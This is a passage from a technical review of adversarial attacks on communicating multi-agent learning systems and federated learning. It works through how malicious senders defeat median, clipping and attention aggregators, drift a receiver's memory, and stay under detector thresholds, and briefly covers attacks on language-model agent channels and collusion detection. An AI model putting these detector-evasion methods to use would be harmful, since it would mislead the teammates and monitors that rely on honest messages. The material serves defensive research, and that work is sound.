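The actor-critic method was tested on ten agents that had to form a circle around a landmark, with one or two altered transmissions. Its reward curves matched those of training without an attack, while agents trained with the trimmed mean or the projection method of Figura and colleagues earned lower rewards. The communication networks satisfied the robustness condition that the projection method needs, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But the agents used small neural networks, which the convergence proof doesn't cover.

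### What carries over to messages sent while acting

The convergence results don't carry over to teammate messages. They depend on a parameter vector that all agents should eventually share, and honest disagreement shrinks as the agents approach it. Messages have no such common value, so averaging them until teammates agreed would dilute the scout's report. The robustness condition also matters less, because a receiver that merges messages once and then acts needs enough honest senders but doesn't have to reach agreement with other agents.

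An attack on shared parameters leaves the agents with a bad policy, but if they act without communicating after training, the attacker has no more messages to alter. A team that communicates while it acts remains open to attack for as long as it operates.

The two attacks on agent 0 would work the same way on a single merge of messages, but the attacker would need to know the other messages in advance.

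The projection method trims what each vector implies for a prediction, instead of trimming thousands of separate coordinates. This idea also seems useful for messages. A receiver that has to act can do much the same by taking the median, across messages, of the action scores they produce, as described earlier.

Cross-checking carries over best when the attacker alters messages in transit. The receiver compares copies of one sender's message, so it doesn't matter how much honest teammates' messages differ from one another. A lone scout's report would get through intact, whereas a median would discard it. However, cross-checking requires a second round of communication before every action. With messages of 64 numbers, the ten-agent network in the first row of the table would carry up to 22,656 numbers per step instead of 3,072. Moving cars also may not always have three separate paths to every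 teammate they need to hear.

Cross-checking doesn't help if the sender itself is malicious. If a malicious scout reports a false target to all its neighbours, they relay the report faithfully, every copy matches, and the receiver accepts it.

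## Attacks computed through a known aggregator and policy

For each coordinate of a false message, an attacker must choose whether to push the merged value up or down. An attacker that knows only how honest messages vary has to guess, but one with a copy of the receiver's policy can calculate which direction does more harm. For most aggregators, the whole attack then takes a few lines of arithmetic.

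### One step against a median

The lead is the receiver's score for its best action minus its score for the next best. The rate at which the lead changes as coordinate j of the merged vector rises is gⱼ. An attacker with the policy can compute these rates by running the policy on an estimate of the honest average and differentiating the lead.

For an odd number of messages, the attacker can place the median anywhere between h((n + 1)/2 − f) and h((n + 1)/2). It chooses the lower limit where gⱼ is positive and the upper limit where gⱼ is negative. To first order, the lead falls by

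|g₁|s₁ + |g₂|s₂ + … + |g_d|s_d

where sⱼ is the distance from the honest average to the chosen limit. In the running example the limits are 1.0 and 1.1 and the honest average is 1.05, so every s is 0.05. With 64 coordinates and rates of 1 or −1, the lead falls by 64 × 0.05 = 3.2. A car that preferred braking by 3 would now advance, because of a message made up entirely of 1.0s and 1.1s, numbers that honest teammates also sent.

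The formula treats the scores as linear. If the lead's curvature is at most β in any direction, the error is at most βδ²/2, where δ is the distance the merged vector moves. Here δ is 0.4, so the error is at most 0.08β.

The attacker doesn't need to know the honest values, since sending −100 and 100 gives the same medians as sending 1.0 and 1.1. It does need to know the signs of the rates, which depend on what the receiver is observing at that moment. The lead falls by 1.6 on average if the attacker gets each sign right 75% of the time, but the average effect is zero if it guesses.

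### The same step against other rules

Against the trimmed mean, the attacker makes the same choice in each coordinate, but the limits are averages of several honest values. In the running example with b = 1, these limits are also 1.0 and 1.1, so the lead again falls by 3.2.

Clipping limits the length of a malicious message's difference from a reference point. The attacker therefore uses the full length R and points it directly against the rates. If the reference point is the honest average and R leaves the honest messages unclipped, the lead falls by

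(f/n) × R × |g|

where |g| is the length of the vector of rates, or 8 for 64 rates of size 1. The honest messages are about 0.89 from their average, so R = 1 is enough, and the lead falls by 8/5 = 1.6. With capped attention, a malicious sender that raises its score can get a weight of c instead of 1/n. For c = 0.3 and the same clipping, the lead falls by 0.3 × 8 = 2.4.

The damage under the median depends on the sum of the rates' absolute values, while the damage under clipping depends on their Euclidean norm. This difference can change which rule is better. The table compares the rules for n = 5, f = 1 and d = 64, with |g| = 8 throughout.

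| Rule | Rates of ±1 in all coordinates | Rate of 8 in one coordinate, 0 elsewhere | Rates of ±1, honest senders split in 8 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.2 | 0.4 | 22.8 |
| Trimmed mean, b = 1 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 9.5 |
| Average after clipping | 1.6 | 1.6 | 11.5 |
| Attention capped at 0.3, after clipping | 2.4 | 2.4 | 17.3 |

In the last column, two honest teammates send 1 and two send 6 in each of eight coordinates. Those coordinates account for 20 of the median's 22.8. The clipping radius has to rise to 7.2 to leave the honest messages unchanged, so clipping also gets much worse, and the trimmed mean does best.

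If the policy reacts equally to k coordinates and ignores the rest, the median does better than clipping when k is below 16. The table's figures for the clipped rules are too favorable because they assume clipping around the honest average, which no receiver knows. If the receiver clips around its own message, R has to be about 1.4, because that message differs from the average about as much as a teammate's does. The first column then becomes about 2.2 for the clipped average and 3.4 for capped attention. Clipping around zero with R = 8.6 gives 13.8 if half the rates are positive. The plain mean and ordinary softmax attention have no limit.

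A designer can make this comparison without running any attack, using a recording of the trained team's honest messages and the policy's rates at each step to compute how far the lead could fall under each rule. A single false message could change the action at the steps where that possible fall exceeds the lead.

### Searching for stronger attacks

A single step may not find the most harmful message when the policy is strongly curved or when a sender chooses its attention key and value together. In these cases, testers usually use projected gradient descent. It starts from the honest message, takes a small step in the direction that most increases the harm, moves back to the nearest permitted message if the step went outside the limit, and repeats.

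The search can take much longer than a real attacker has. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* gives a rate of 10 to 20 exchanges per second for vehicles that share what they perceive, while one white-box attack on such systems, described below, takes five to nine seconds per message. The delay doesn't matter in an evaluation, which aims to find the worst message, and someone may later develop a fast version.

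The median gives this search no gradient in coordinates where the malicious value isn't the middle one, as with the vehicles' feature maps. The tester can use a smooth approximation such as the soft median, or compute the true median but pass the gradient back as if the aggregator were the mean. The second option gives the sender gⱼ/n in every coordinate, which has the right sign everywhere. If many steps of descent do less harm than the one-step formula's message, the search has failed and its result can't be used to judge the defence.

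A learned attacker is another way around flat gradients. Xue and colleagues trained a network by trial and error to lower the team's reward. This needs no gradient through the receiver, so the same method works against a median, a vote or a filter that makes yes-or-no decisions. It also accounts for harm that appears several steps later. Blumenkamp and Prorok instead trained their self-interested agent by following how its messages changed the probabilities of its teammates' actions. That requires a channel that passes gradients, and a median would block most of the signal. Learned attackers can get stuck during training, and a failed attacker looks the same as a strong defence, so testers need several training runs.

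### Testing against the wrong attack

Testing the median with an attack built for the mean can understate the damage an attacker can do. An attack on the mean needs to change only one coordinate. With a rate of 1, a message with −100 in that coordinate and honest values elsewhere lowers the lead by 20.2 under the mean, about 400 times as much as the 0.05 it causes under the median. A message built for the median lowers the lead under the median by 3.2, which is 64 times as much as the reused message.

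Xue and colleagues measured a similar effect on acting agents. Their message filter detects suspicious messages and rewrites them to resemble what the sender would have sent. Against the attacker it was trained with, the filter restored CommNet's return in the hunting game to nearly its original level and raised TarMAC's success rate on the easy traffic map from 87.2% to 96.4%. Much of this protection was lost when they froze the filter and trained the attacker again. CommNet's return then fell by about 30% in one variant of the game and 20% in the other, compared with 40% and 33% with no filter.

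Their remedy is to train attackers and filters in turn, keep all of them, and have the defender pick a filter at random with calculated probabilities. Expected return was higher than with a single filter in all six settings, but only by 2.5% and 11% in the two hunting games. The attackers in this comparison came from the training process, so a better attacker could still exist.

### Choosing which messages to attack, and when

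In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen and colleagues asked which messages, victim and steps a white-box attacker should choose if it can change each message by a distance of at most 1.

The attack takes the derivative of a measure of harm with respect to each number in a message and sums the absolute values. The same sum appears in the median's formula when every shift is equal. The attacker alters the messages with the highest sums, using 20 steps of projected gradient descent. It targets the agent with the largest total and attacks only when that total exceeds a threshold.

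The experiments used three losses to measure harm. The usual loss only makes the victim's preferred action less likely. The maximum loss pushes the victim toward the action it rates worst, and the weighted loss pushes it toward each alternative in proportion to how badly it rates that action.

The teams used two kinds of communication. In observation sharing, agents send what they see. In RIAL (Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning), an agent picks its message from a short list the same way it picks an action. The list here had four pairs of numbers, such as (1, 1) and (1, −1). The table shows the team's reward per episode without an attack and with the maximum-loss attack applied in about 75% of steps.

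| Task | Observation sharing, no attack | Observation sharing, attacked | RIAL, no attack | RIAL, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 3 agents | 1.56 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Predator and prey, 4 directions | 42.4 | 31.4 | 38.8 | 39.5 |
| Predator and prey, with diagonals | 35.6 | 19.4 | 35.5 | 29.7 |
| Small junction, up to 5 cars | −1.33 | −18.3 | −1.85 | −2.08 |
| Large junction, up to 20 cars | −28.2 | −177.6 | −25.8 | −26.1 |

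When cars shared observations, the new attack raised collisions at the large junction from 0.14 per episode to about 14, though it falsified only one car's incoming messages at any step. An older timing rule, which attacks when the gap between the best and worst action scores is widest, caused 22 per episode there at the same attack rate.

An attack can change the victim's action without doing much harm. At the large junction, one of the older timing rules changed the action at every attacked step but left the reward almost unchanged, at −29.2. The choice of loss also affected the harm. With 25% of steps attacked, the reward was −31.1 under the usual loss and −152.2 under the maximum loss. These cars can only stop or go, so both losses push toward the same change of action, and the difference probably comes from timing. The gradient of the usual loss is largest when the car is nearly indifferent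 between the two actions, while the gradient of the maximum loss is largest when the car strongly prefers one, which is when a mistake does more harm.

Ranking the messages helped less. At the small junction with half the steps attacked, the reward was −9.82 with ranked messages and −7.52 with randomly chosen ones. At the large junction, ranking made no clear difference. Standen and colleagues report that ranking did at least as well as random choice in 29 of 30 scenarios.

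RIAL resisted the attack at the junctions, where the maximum-loss attack changed the victim's action in at most 6% of attacked steps. The limit on changes may partly explain this, since two RIAL messages that differ in one number are 2 apart and the attacker could move a message only half that distance. A receiver could also round every incoming message to the nearest valid one, as the paper suggests. That would remove small alterations but wouldn't stop a malicious sender from sending the wrong valid message.

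In the navigation game with observation sharing, light attacks raised the reward from 1.56 to 1.98. Standen and colleagues' explanation is that the teams had settled on mediocre policies, so a forced change of action sometimes helped. The accuracy of the receiver's scores limits how much harm an attack computed from them can do, and this includes the one-step attack on the median.

None of these teams had a defence. The ranking would need changing for a team that merges messages with a median, because a message then has a nonzero rate only in the coordinates where it is the middle value. The sum would measure where a message happens to lie more than what an attacker could do with it. Ranking by how far the lead could fall would avoid this.

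### Protection that remained in recent tests

Since 2025, researchers have run tests of this kind most often on vehicles that share feature maps. *Pretend Benign* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on defences that look for disagreement between vehicles. The attacker leaves its shared features unchanged where the victim has a clear view, but hides real objects and adds false ones where the victim sees poorly or not at all and so most needs its teammates.

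Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*, measured this attack against several defences. One defence, FLD, rejected the malicious vehicle every time under all the older attacks they tried, but accepted it in 86% to 100% of cases under Pretend Benign, depending on the dataset. The table shows detection precision on simulated traffic for one detector. They computed the transferred attack on five other detectors, without access to the victim's model.

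| Defence | Pretend Benign, model known | Transferred attack, model unknown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| ROBOSAC, which samples teammates until their results agree | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| FLD, which compares features | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| GLST, which estimates trust | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| STTrust, which also compares successive frames | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Malicious vehicle removed | 0.89 | 0.89 |

ROBOSAC lowered precision under attack from 0.62 to 0.46 when the detector merged maps by attention. Keeping the model secret weakened the attack but didn't stop it. Lin and colleagues' STTrust recovered nearly all the lost precision, but these attacks were designed to beat checks on a single frame. An attacker that also kept its false objects moving smoothly from frame to frame would be a harder test.

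Several studies also tested LUCIA, the closest of these defences to a discounted attention layer. It measures how far each vehicle's whole feature map is from the others and lowers the attention weight of vehicles that differ most. *GLST* (2026) found that it worked well against one attacker, but with two Pretend Benign attackers its average trust score was 0.68 for honest vehicles and 0.62 for malicious ones, too close to separate them. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, moving one car in the scene changed about 50 of the map's 140,000 locations. Because LUCIA averages distance over the whole map, its trust score changed by less than 0.02. That study's own detector looks only at the region around each important object, and it caught 58% to 84% of these attacks while wrongly flagging 5% of normal cases.

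In *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026), LUCIA scored between about 0.47 and 0.54 at telling malicious vehicles from honest ones, where random guessing scores 0.5. Some of the attacks in that test were ordinary gradient attacks, so a specially adapted attacker doesn't explain the poor result.

In federated learning, *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) tested norm clipping against a client that scales its false update to exactly the clipping radius, as the one-step attack does. One such client could plant a backdoor at any radius that still let the model learn. Median-of-means, which is bucketing followed by a median, withstood one malicious client in 20 but failed against more.

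Choosing defences at random can make them harder for an attacker to plan against. *MESA* (2026) tested this on teams of language-model agents, where the defender could protect two communication channels and the attacker could corrupt three. Always protecting the two most important channels held the attack's success rate to 9.2%, but the rate rose to 58.3% when the attacker knew which channels were protected. Protecting two channels chosen at random from the four most important gave a rate of 12.8%, which rose to 47.8% when the attacker knew the selection rule but not which two had been chosen.

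Random sampling does not reduce the attack's effect on a median in the running example. Suppose the receiver takes the median of three messages drawn at random from the five. The sample includes the malicious message 60% of the time. When it does, the attacker can push the median down to the lower of the two honest values, which is on average 0.083 below the honest average. The expected shift is 0.6 × 0.083 = 0.05, the same as without sampling. Random choice helps against an attacker that has to guess which messages will count, but here the same message is the most harmful for every draw.

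Median-based aggregators have given graph networks some protection against adapted attacks. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* found that a network with the soft median was four to five times as accurate as an ordinary one under a direct attack that could change as many links as the graph contained. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023) later tested a range of defences with attacks on one node at a time. The soft median was one of only three that clearly beat an undefended network, but the accuracy of all three collapsed as the attacker changed more of a node's links.

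## Attacks that build up in the receiver's memory

Most communicating agents keep a recurrent state, a vector that the network updates at every step to carry information from earlier messages into later decisions. A median limits the error each time the agent merges messages, but small errors in the same direction can add up in this state.

### A constant shift and random noise

Take a state with one number, which keeps nine tenths of its old value and adds the merged message c:

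h(t) = 0.9 h(t − 1) + c(t)

If a malicious sender shifts c by 0.05 at every step, as it can against the median in the running example, the error in the state after t steps is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9ᵗ). The error is 0.26 after seven steps and 0.45 after 22, and it levels off at 0.5, ten times the shift. Honest noise that is independent from step to step partly cancels over time. If its standard deviation in c is 0.05, the resulting standard deviation in the state is 0.05/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.115, only 2.3 times as large.

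| Share of the old state kept | Growth of a constant shift | Growth of independent noise | Growth of a shift that alternates in sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7.1 | 0.50 |

Honest information that is repeated at every step also grows tenfold. If the honest average is 1.05 at every step, the state settles at 10.5, so a false 0.5 is under 5% of it. The attacker gains more against brief messages. A warning of 1, sent once, adds 1 to the state and then fades. After seven steps, it is smaller than the 0.5 that a constant shift has built up.

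The earlier limit on lost return, 2Lδ/(1 − γ), assumed that the receiver has no memory. In the linear case, δ must be ten times larger. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the limit rises from 10 to 100, the largest possible loss, so it no longer constrains the loss.

### Gates and saturation

Real recurrent units are not linear. A simplified gated unit computes

h(t) = (1 − z) h(t − 1) + z × tanh(c(t) + u h(t − 1))

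Here u is a learned weight, and z is a gate between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and the old state. The function tanh maps its input to between −1 and 1, so no attack can push the state outside that range.

With z = 0.1, u = 0 and small inputs, the state is a running average. A constant shift of 0.05 then causes an error of 0.05, compared with 0.5 in the linear case, but the noise also shrinks to 0.23 times its size in a single message. Relative to the noise, the shift is 4.4 times as large as in a single message, as in the linear case. A policy trained on a state with so little noise may react to small differences in it.

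With u = 2, the unit can store a yes-or-no fact, because without input it rests at either −0.96 or 0.96. If the state starts at 0, a shift of only 0.05 per step pushes it past 0.5 after 29 steps and eventually to 0.96. Saturation protects a state already resting at 0.96, so an opposing shift smaller than 0.53 never flips it, however long the attack lasts.

A malicious message can also target the gate. Lowering z from 0.1 to 0.01 lets new warnings into the state at a tenth of their usual strength, and raising z to 1 erases the memory. A robust aggregator limits this attack too, if the gate receives only the merged vector.

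### Rules without memory

In federated learning the model's parameters accumulate errors, since each round adds to the result of the last. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that a large class of aggregators can't prevent this. The class includes every rule whose result stays the same when workers swap names between rounds, such as the median, the trimmed mean or Krum applied to each round separately. For any such rule and enough workers, there is a training problem where the expected excess loss stays above a constant times

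(f/n) × σ²/λ

where σ² is the variance of honest gradients and λ is the smallest curvature of the loss. More rounds of training don't lower it.

A receiver that records who sent each message can detect some attacks that can't be seen in any single step. Suppose that at every step one of five teammates sends 1 and the others send 0. In one team, all the agents are honest, and the 1 comes from a scout chosen at random at each step. In another, a malicious agent sends the 1 every time. Any single step looks the same in both teams, but chance would pick the same agent ten times in a row only about once in two million tries.

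The record is useful only if the malicious senders stay the same. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if the malicious senders can change from round to round, the lower limit applies to every algorithm. An attacker that alters messages in transit could cause such changes by falsifying a different teammate's message at each step.

Their remedy is worker momentum, a running average that reduces the noise in honest vectors but not a constant shift. If each worker's average keeps a share β = 0.9 of its old value at every step, a shift of 0.3 honest standard deviations becomes one of 1.3, which is much harder to hide. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training with momentum converges for any aggregator whose squared error is at most a constant times f/n times the honest variance. After T rounds, the average squared length of the gradient is on the order of √(σ²/T × (1/n + f/n)), which falls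 to zero as T grows.

A receiver could keep such a running average for each teammate's messages, so that a malicious sender couldn't skip the smoothing. But this also delays honest warnings. When a teammate switches from sending 0 to 1, the average passes 0.5 only at the seventh step, which may be too late for a car at a junction.

### The known reference point of centered clipping

Momentum also makes the direction of attacks more consistent. In *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, momentum with β = 0.9 raised the cosine similarity between consecutive small shifts from 0.94 to 0.995.

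The paper's attack exploits the default reference point of centered clipping, which is the previous round's aggregate. Clients receive the updated model in every round, so an attacker who knows the learning rate can work out that aggregate. Earlier attacks added their error to the current honest average instead. Suppose this average is 3 from the reference point, the attacker adds an error of 1 at right angles to the difference, and the clipping radius R is 1. The false vector is then 3.16 from the reference point, and only 0.32 of the error remains after clipping. If the attacker adds the same error to the reference point itself, the distance is 1 and the full error remains.

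The attack places its error at right angles to a reference point close to the previous aggregate. Under momentum this point moves slowly, so the errors of successive rounds line up, and each new reference point already contains part of the earlier error. Checking the vectors' directions wouldn't expose the attack. With β = 0.9 and R = 0.1, the false vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 with the reference point, compared with 0.2 for honest ones, so the honest clients looked like the outliers.

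With 5 of 25 clients malicious, similar data across clients and β = 0.99, the attack lowered the accuracy of centered clipping by nearly 35% on CIFAR-10 and by 40% on CIFAR-100. On unevenly split CIFAR-10 data, clipping with momentum and a radius of R = 0.1 failed to learn even without an attacker, so the earlier finding that the radius hardly matters doesn't extend to uneven data.

The proposed defence makes the reference point hard to predict. The server sorts clients by their similarity to the previous aggregate and forms groups by drawing clients at random from different parts of the sorted list. It then clips each group's average around the previous group's result. With β = 0.9, accuracy under attack was close to accuracy without one. The test used an attack tuned against ordinary centered clipping, so one adapted to the groups might do more damage.

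A team has the same weakness if its receivers clip around their previous merged vector and every agent receives the same messages, because a malicious teammate can then compute that vector too. Even if the honest messages never change, one malicious sender in five can hold that vector R/4 away from the honest average. This offset builds up to an error of 2.5R in the linear state. If a receiver instead clips around its own encoding, the attacker has to guess what the receiver sees, which is easier for a nearby teammate.

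### Adding up each sender's deviations

A receiver can also use its record of past messages to exclude senders. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proposed SafeguardSGD, which does this for training:

1. Add up each worker's gradients since the start of a time window.
2. As a reference, pick a worker whose sum is within a threshold of the sums of more than half the workers.
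3. Exclude every worker whose sum is more than twice the threshold away from the reference.
4. Average the current gradients of the remaining workers.

After t steps, random noise separates the sums of honest workers in proportion to √t, but a constant shift moves a malicious worker's sum in proportion to t, so the shift eventually stands out, however small it is. The proof assumes that all honest workers estimate the same gradient and that the noise is bounded.

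The experiments used ten workers, four of them malicious, and two windows, one covering a single pass through the training data and the other covering six. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, where training on honest gradients alone reached 91.7%.

| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Median | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift, 0.3σ | 91.8% | 21.4% | 22.0% |
| Reversed gradient | 92.1% | 22.0% | 59.7% |
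| Reversed gradient × 0.6 | 89.3% | 21.4% | 23.1% |
| Reversed gradient × 0.7 | 92.1% | 21.6% | 20.0% |

Allen-Zhu and colleagues chose the factor of 0.6 to stay under the threshold. At that factor, SafeguardSGD excluded none of the malicious workers, but accuracy fell by only 2.4 points. At 0.7, it began to catch some of them. Karimireddy and colleagues object that permanent exclusion is risky, and that readmitting everyone at the end of each window makes the results sensitive to the window's length.

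### How many steps a test needs

Suppose a receiver sums each teammate's deviations in the same way. Each number in an honest message varies independently from step to step, with standard deviation σ around an average the receiver knows. A malicious sender instead sends that average plus zσ at every step. After t steps, the honest sum has a standard deviation of σ√t, and the malicious sum is zσt. If the threshold is four standard deviations, the receiver detects the sender after (4/z)² steps. With 64 independent numbers, the receiver can test the squared length of the vector of sums, which takes about 1.7/z² steps.

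| Shift per step | Steps to detect, one number | Steps to detect, 64 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 16 | 2 |
| 0.5σ | 64 | 7 |
| 0.3σ | 178 | 19 |
| 0.1σ | 1,600 | 171 |

Long messages make the median less accurate, but they also make a shift in every coordinate easier to detect, because each coordinate adds evidence. An attacker can avoid this by shifting only the few coordinates that most affect the policy. In the running example, the shift of 0.05 is 0.45σ, so the test on one number needs 80 steps to detect it, while the error in the linear state reaches 90% of its final size in 22 steps.

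An attacker that knows the threshold can also stay just below it. If the message is a single number, the attacker can shift it by an average of 0.33σ per step over a 150-step episode, or 0.8σ over a 25-step episode. SafeguardSGD can tolerate a similar allowance because training lasts long enough for the permitted shift per step to become tiny.

A better test can't fully solve the problem of short episodes. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) describes a sequential test that limits the chance of any false alarm during an episode to a chosen level α. The test raises an alarm when a running measure of the evidence reaches 1/α. The paper applies this idea to collusion and leaves large-scale testing to future work. For normally distributed noise and a shift of 0.3σ in one number, the logarithm of the evidence grows by 0.045 per step on average, even if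 the designer knows the size of the shift in advance. At α = 1%, the test takes about 100 steps to raise an alarm, and no test that is sure to catch the attacker eventually can be faster on average with the same false alarm rate.

### Detectors on acting agents

Running tests exist for teams of acting agents, but they check actions instead of messages. In *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023) trained a recurrent network to predict each teammate's next action from the observer's own observations. The score at each step is the logarithm of the ratio of the chosen action's predicted probability to that of the most likely action. The observer averages these scores and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold.

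In a StarCraft battle with ten agents and up to 150 steps, the detector took fewer than 10 steps on average to catch the standard attacks, with almost no false alarms. When an attack began at a random step in the first half of the episode, detection took up to about 20 steps. In a chase game of 25 steps, detection took a larger share of the episode because almost any action was plausible in the first few steps.

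Kazari and colleagues also trained an attacker to avoid the detector. In most tasks, it could stay hidden only by doing less harm. But in a food-gathering game, it did as much harm as the unrestricted attack, and the detector caught it in only about 20% of episodes. They suggest this happened because agents whose observations have little in common can't judge one another well, and because a task that needs precise cooperation can fail after a small change in one agent's behaviour.

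Averaging over a whole episode also lets good behaviour offset bad. In *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025), the detector correctly flagged a hostile robot at the start of a task, but the robot's later normal actions moved its average back above the threshold. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + deviation(t) − w)

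The allowance w stops ordinary variation from adding up. Suppose a sender behaves normally for 100 steps and then deviates by one standard deviation at every step. With w = 0.5 and a threshold of 5, CUSUM raises an alarm about 10 steps after the change, while an average over the whole episode takes 100 steps after the change to reach half a standard deviation. But a steady deviation of 0.3 is smaller than w, so it adds nothing to the CUSUM total on average.

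Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used two such sums per teammate, one for each direction, on continuous actions such as motor forces. They report a detection score above 0.95 against the most harmful attacks in all four test environments; random guessing would score 0.5. Those attacks took over an agent's actions, so they were probably easier to notice than a slow shift in its messages.

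### False alarms and resets

An honest teammate can look exactly like a slow attacker. A scout that stays beside a target sends 1 at every step while the others send 0, so its summed deviation also grows in proportion to t. If its messages differ from the average by a constant 1σ, the test on one number excludes it after 16 steps, while the team needs its reports.

The receiver should therefore predict what an honest sender in that position would send, compare each message with that prediction, as the Gaussian process filter does, and add up the differences over time. This works only if other agents can see part of the same scene. If they can't, the receiver can lower the sender's weight instead of excluding it, which does less harm when the suspicion is wrong.

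Monitoring the team's return is a poor substitute for testing each sender, because a harmful message does its damage long before a change in the return is detected. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) monitored returns in a game where one agent guides another to a landmark, and changed the task after 20,000 episodes. In one scenario, a test on smoothed returns detected the change after about 104 episodes, but it had already raised about 300 alarms before the change happened. Their own detector raised only about 11 early alarms but took about 251 episodes to detect the change.

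Resetting the recurrent state limits drift without having to identify the attacker. If the linear state returns to zero every ten steps, a shift of 0.05 per step can build up to only 0.33, but the receiver also loses honest warnings from before the reset. A receiver could keep its own observations in a separate state and reset only the state built from messages. Resetting a detector's sums readmits honest teammates after false alarms, but it also lets the attacker deviate further before being flagged.

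Excluding a sender doesn't undo the effect its earlier messages had on the receiver's state. The receiver could store recent messages and run the recurrent unit again without those from the excluded sender. For 50 steps, five senders and 64 numbers per message, that means storing only 16,000 numbers.

In a short episode, the attacker may finish before any test has enough evidence to detect the attack. The linear state's error reaches 93% of its final value after 25 steps. Teams that stay together could keep each sender's record between episodes, but cars that meet once at a junction have no earlier record to use.

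None of the studies described so far directly tested slow drift through the memory of communicating agents. The learned attackers of Xue and colleagues could have exploited memory, since their training rewarded harm that appeared several steps later, but the results don't separate harm through memory from immediate harm. A designer could measure the effect of memory by adding a small shift to a trained team's merged messages, once with a constant sign and once with a sign that alternates each step. In the linear example, the constant shift would cause 19 times as much error in the state, so a similar drop in return under both shifts would suggest that memory matters little for that team.
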